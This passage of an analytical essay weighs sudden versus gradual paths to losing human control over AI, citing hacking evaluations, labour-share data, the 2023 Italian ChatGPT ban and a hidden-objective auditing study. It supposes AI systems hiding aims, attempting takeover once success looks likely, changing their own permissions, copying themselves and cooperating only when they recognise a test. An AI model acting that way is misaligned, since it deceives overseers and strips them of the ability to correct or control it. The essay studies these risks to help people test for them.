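A 1.7-fold speed-up somewhat raises the chance of a sudden path, because self-improvement is central to the main account of how a sudden loss of control would happen. But such a speed-up is also compatible with the gradual view, and a faster laboratory could equally deliver honest AI to employers sooner.

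### Smooth progress and abrupt effects

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest such test so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, succeeded in every completed run.

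A jump like this can come from steady improvement. In an earlier AISI test with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. These were the first successful break-ins, although the average number of steps completed had risen by only about a third.

In this invented example, a model must complete all 32 steps, every step is equally hard, and each new model fails half as often as the one before.

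| Chance of failing a step | Chance of finishing with one try per step | Chance of finishing with two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | almost 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10% | 3% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% | 92% |

With two tries per step, the chance of finishing rises from almost nothing to 92% in three releases, even though the models improve at the same rate throughout. The change can be even sharper if a single obstacle prevents success. A burglar who fails every night because he can't open the safe may succeed every night once he learns how.

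A gradual fall in the price of AI can cause a sudden change in employment. Suppose an insurer pays $10 for a person to process a claim and would pay $12 for an AI system to do it, and the AI's price falls by 10% a year. After one year the AI costs $10.80, which is still more than a person, so nothing changes. After two years it costs $9.72, and the insurer moves the whole department's work to AI in one budget. Ordinary adoption can therefore be abrupt, at least in a single office, so abruptness alone is not evidence of a takeover.

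Even steady trends are hard to extrapolate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks doubled every eight months, which implies nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year, and newer models have surpassed the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Defences planned around the first estimate would have been badly out of date within a few months.

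An AI system can gain ability abruptly without people losing control of it. AISI's staff chose the target, started the models and read the results afterwards. For people to lose control suddenly, a system would have to use its ability against the people running it, take over something they depend on, and keep control of it while they responded. Companies can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their networks before anyone attacks them.

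However, the result does matter to the argument about hidden aims. In the earlier example, a system would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 30%. If abilities improve in jumps, that chance could go from 5% to 60% in one release. The developers would then never have a version that would attempt a takeover but probably fail.

### Measuring control across a whole society

The gradual view predicts slow changes in whole societies, which are much harder to measure than a model's test scores. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate the degree of disempowerment, but no national statistical office publishes such an estimate. The study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude measured risks to individual users, and adding those up would not show how much influence citizens have over their government.

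Labour's share of income is the obvious first measure, because governments have tracked it for decades. Kulveit and colleagues cite data showing that the US share stayed at around 60% for over a century, and they expect AI to push it gradually towards zero. On a narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, the share averaged about 64% between 1947 and 2000, then fell to about 58% in 2010 and about 54% in late 2025.

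Labour's share of income has fallen, as the gradual view predicts, but the timing gives that view little support. More than half of the fall happened before 2010, when AI had replaced very few workers. At the average pace since 2000, the share would take well over a century to reach zero. If the gradual view is right, the fall should speed up clearly as AI spreads and be largest in the industries that use AI most. If AI were doing a third of office work by 2030 and labour's share were still around 54%, this would be strong evidence against the view.

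Labour's share could also fall a long way without people losing control of the economy, if Davidson is right about the owners of the machines. It would therefore help to track consumer spending as a share of output too, since this indicates how much of the economy serves households. In the US it is around 70%, according to Kulveit and colleagues. That figure should fall if machines increasingly produced things for other machines. A fall would need careful interpretation, though, because a boom in building data centres or railways also lowers the figure for a few years.

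Most figures on government use of AI are counts of tools. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before, and that uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. This growth fits rapid adoption, which is expected under every view, so it doesn't help tell a gradual path from a sudden one. Such inventories also count each program as one use, whether it summarises meetings or picks out benefit claims for investigation.

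Counting decisions instead would give minor ones the same weight as serious ones. A city might make 100,000 decisions a year, of which 99,000 are parking fines and 1,000 are about whether to take a child into care. If AI handled all the fines, it would make 99% of the city's decisions, and taking over the decisions about children as well would raise that figure by only one percentage point. A useful measure would have to weight decisions by how much they matter and record whether anyone could still get them reversed.

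Political scientists measure influence more directly by comparing what people want with what governments do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes in US policy. They found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no separate effect after accounting for the wishes of rich people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree about most policies, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Researchers could use the same method to compare agencies that use AI to draft rules with agencies that don't. But if ordinary citizens had little separate influence to begin with, the measure could not fall much.

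For any measure of human control, recoveries after a decline may be more informative than the overall trend. *Why do we need social singularity?* warns against simply extrapolating trends, because one event can reverse them. If labour's share of income fell for five years and then rose after a wave of strikes, the rise would be evidence that people could still push back. The gradual view expects such recoveries to become smaller and rarer as AI spreads.

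### Withdrawing AI on purpose

The most telling test is to switch AI off and see what happens. Italy had such a test in April 2023, when its data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, more than 8,000 in all. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose sharply.

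Some programmers had probably gone back to their old methods, which suggests that dependence was shallow. But others had probably found a way to keep using ChatGPT, which suggests that the ban failed because users didn't want it. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so the same ban today would be a much harder test.

Accidents provide evidence too. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most American airlines were nearly back to normal within a couple of days, but Delta needed about five and cancelled some 7,000 flights, partly because its system for assigning crews couldn't catch up. The faulty update was the same, so the difference came largely from how each airline had organised itself. AI didn't cause the crash, but an AI outage would probably also show which companies were prepared.

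A planned test could be more informative than either. A tax authority with 200 local offices could pick 20 at random each year, switch off their AI for four weeks, and count the days until each office was handling 90% of its normal work with no more errors than usual. Random selection would prevent managers from volunteering their best-staffed offices. If recovery took four days in the first year, seven in the second and 12 in the third, the authority would know it was losing the ability to work without AI while it still had time to hire people.

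The authority should also record why an office struggled. If the AI system had changed its own permissions or copied itself elsewhere, that would be strong evidence for the sudden view. If the staff no longer knew how to assess a tax return, that would support the accounts of slow dependence. If the staff managed well but the director switched the AI back on early because other offices were faster, the obstacle would be competition.

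Companies could test whether competition keeps them using AI by comparing their losses when one stops alone and when all stop together. Suppose one insurer that stops using AI for a month loses 15% of its new customers, but each insurer loses only 2% when all of them stop. Then competition is keeping the AI in place, and a law that binds every insurer could remove the AI. If insurers lose as much by stopping together as by stopping alone, they have come to need the AI itself.

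Each view should have to risk something in these tests.

| View | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Outside investigators search each new generation of models for hidden aims, using methods that have reliably found aims planted on purpose. | They keep finding the planted aims and no others, even in models well able to deceive people. |
| Loss through ordinary adoption | Agencies and whole industries withdraw AI every year. | Recovery gets no slower as AI use grows, and AI stays off where voters or courts have rejected it. |
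| Slow dependence, then collapse | Connected services, such as hospitals and their suppliers, lose AI without notice in the same week. | Failures stay local and services recover in days, even after many years of heavy use. |
| Adaptation | Regulators publish the results and follow the worst performers. | Most of them change nothing, and take longer to recover the next time. |

No single result would be decisive. An office that recovers quickly today might not in ten years, and a four-week test can't show what happens when the last experienced employee retires. A test in an intensive care ward could also lead to a patient's death, so hospitals could start with appointments and billing, where a slow week does little harm.

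The sudden view is the hardest to test, because a system with hidden aims might recognise the withdrawal as a test and cooperate. Researchers can get around part of this problem by planting the aims themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. An agency that rents its AI from a supplier usually has the same limited access as the fourth team.
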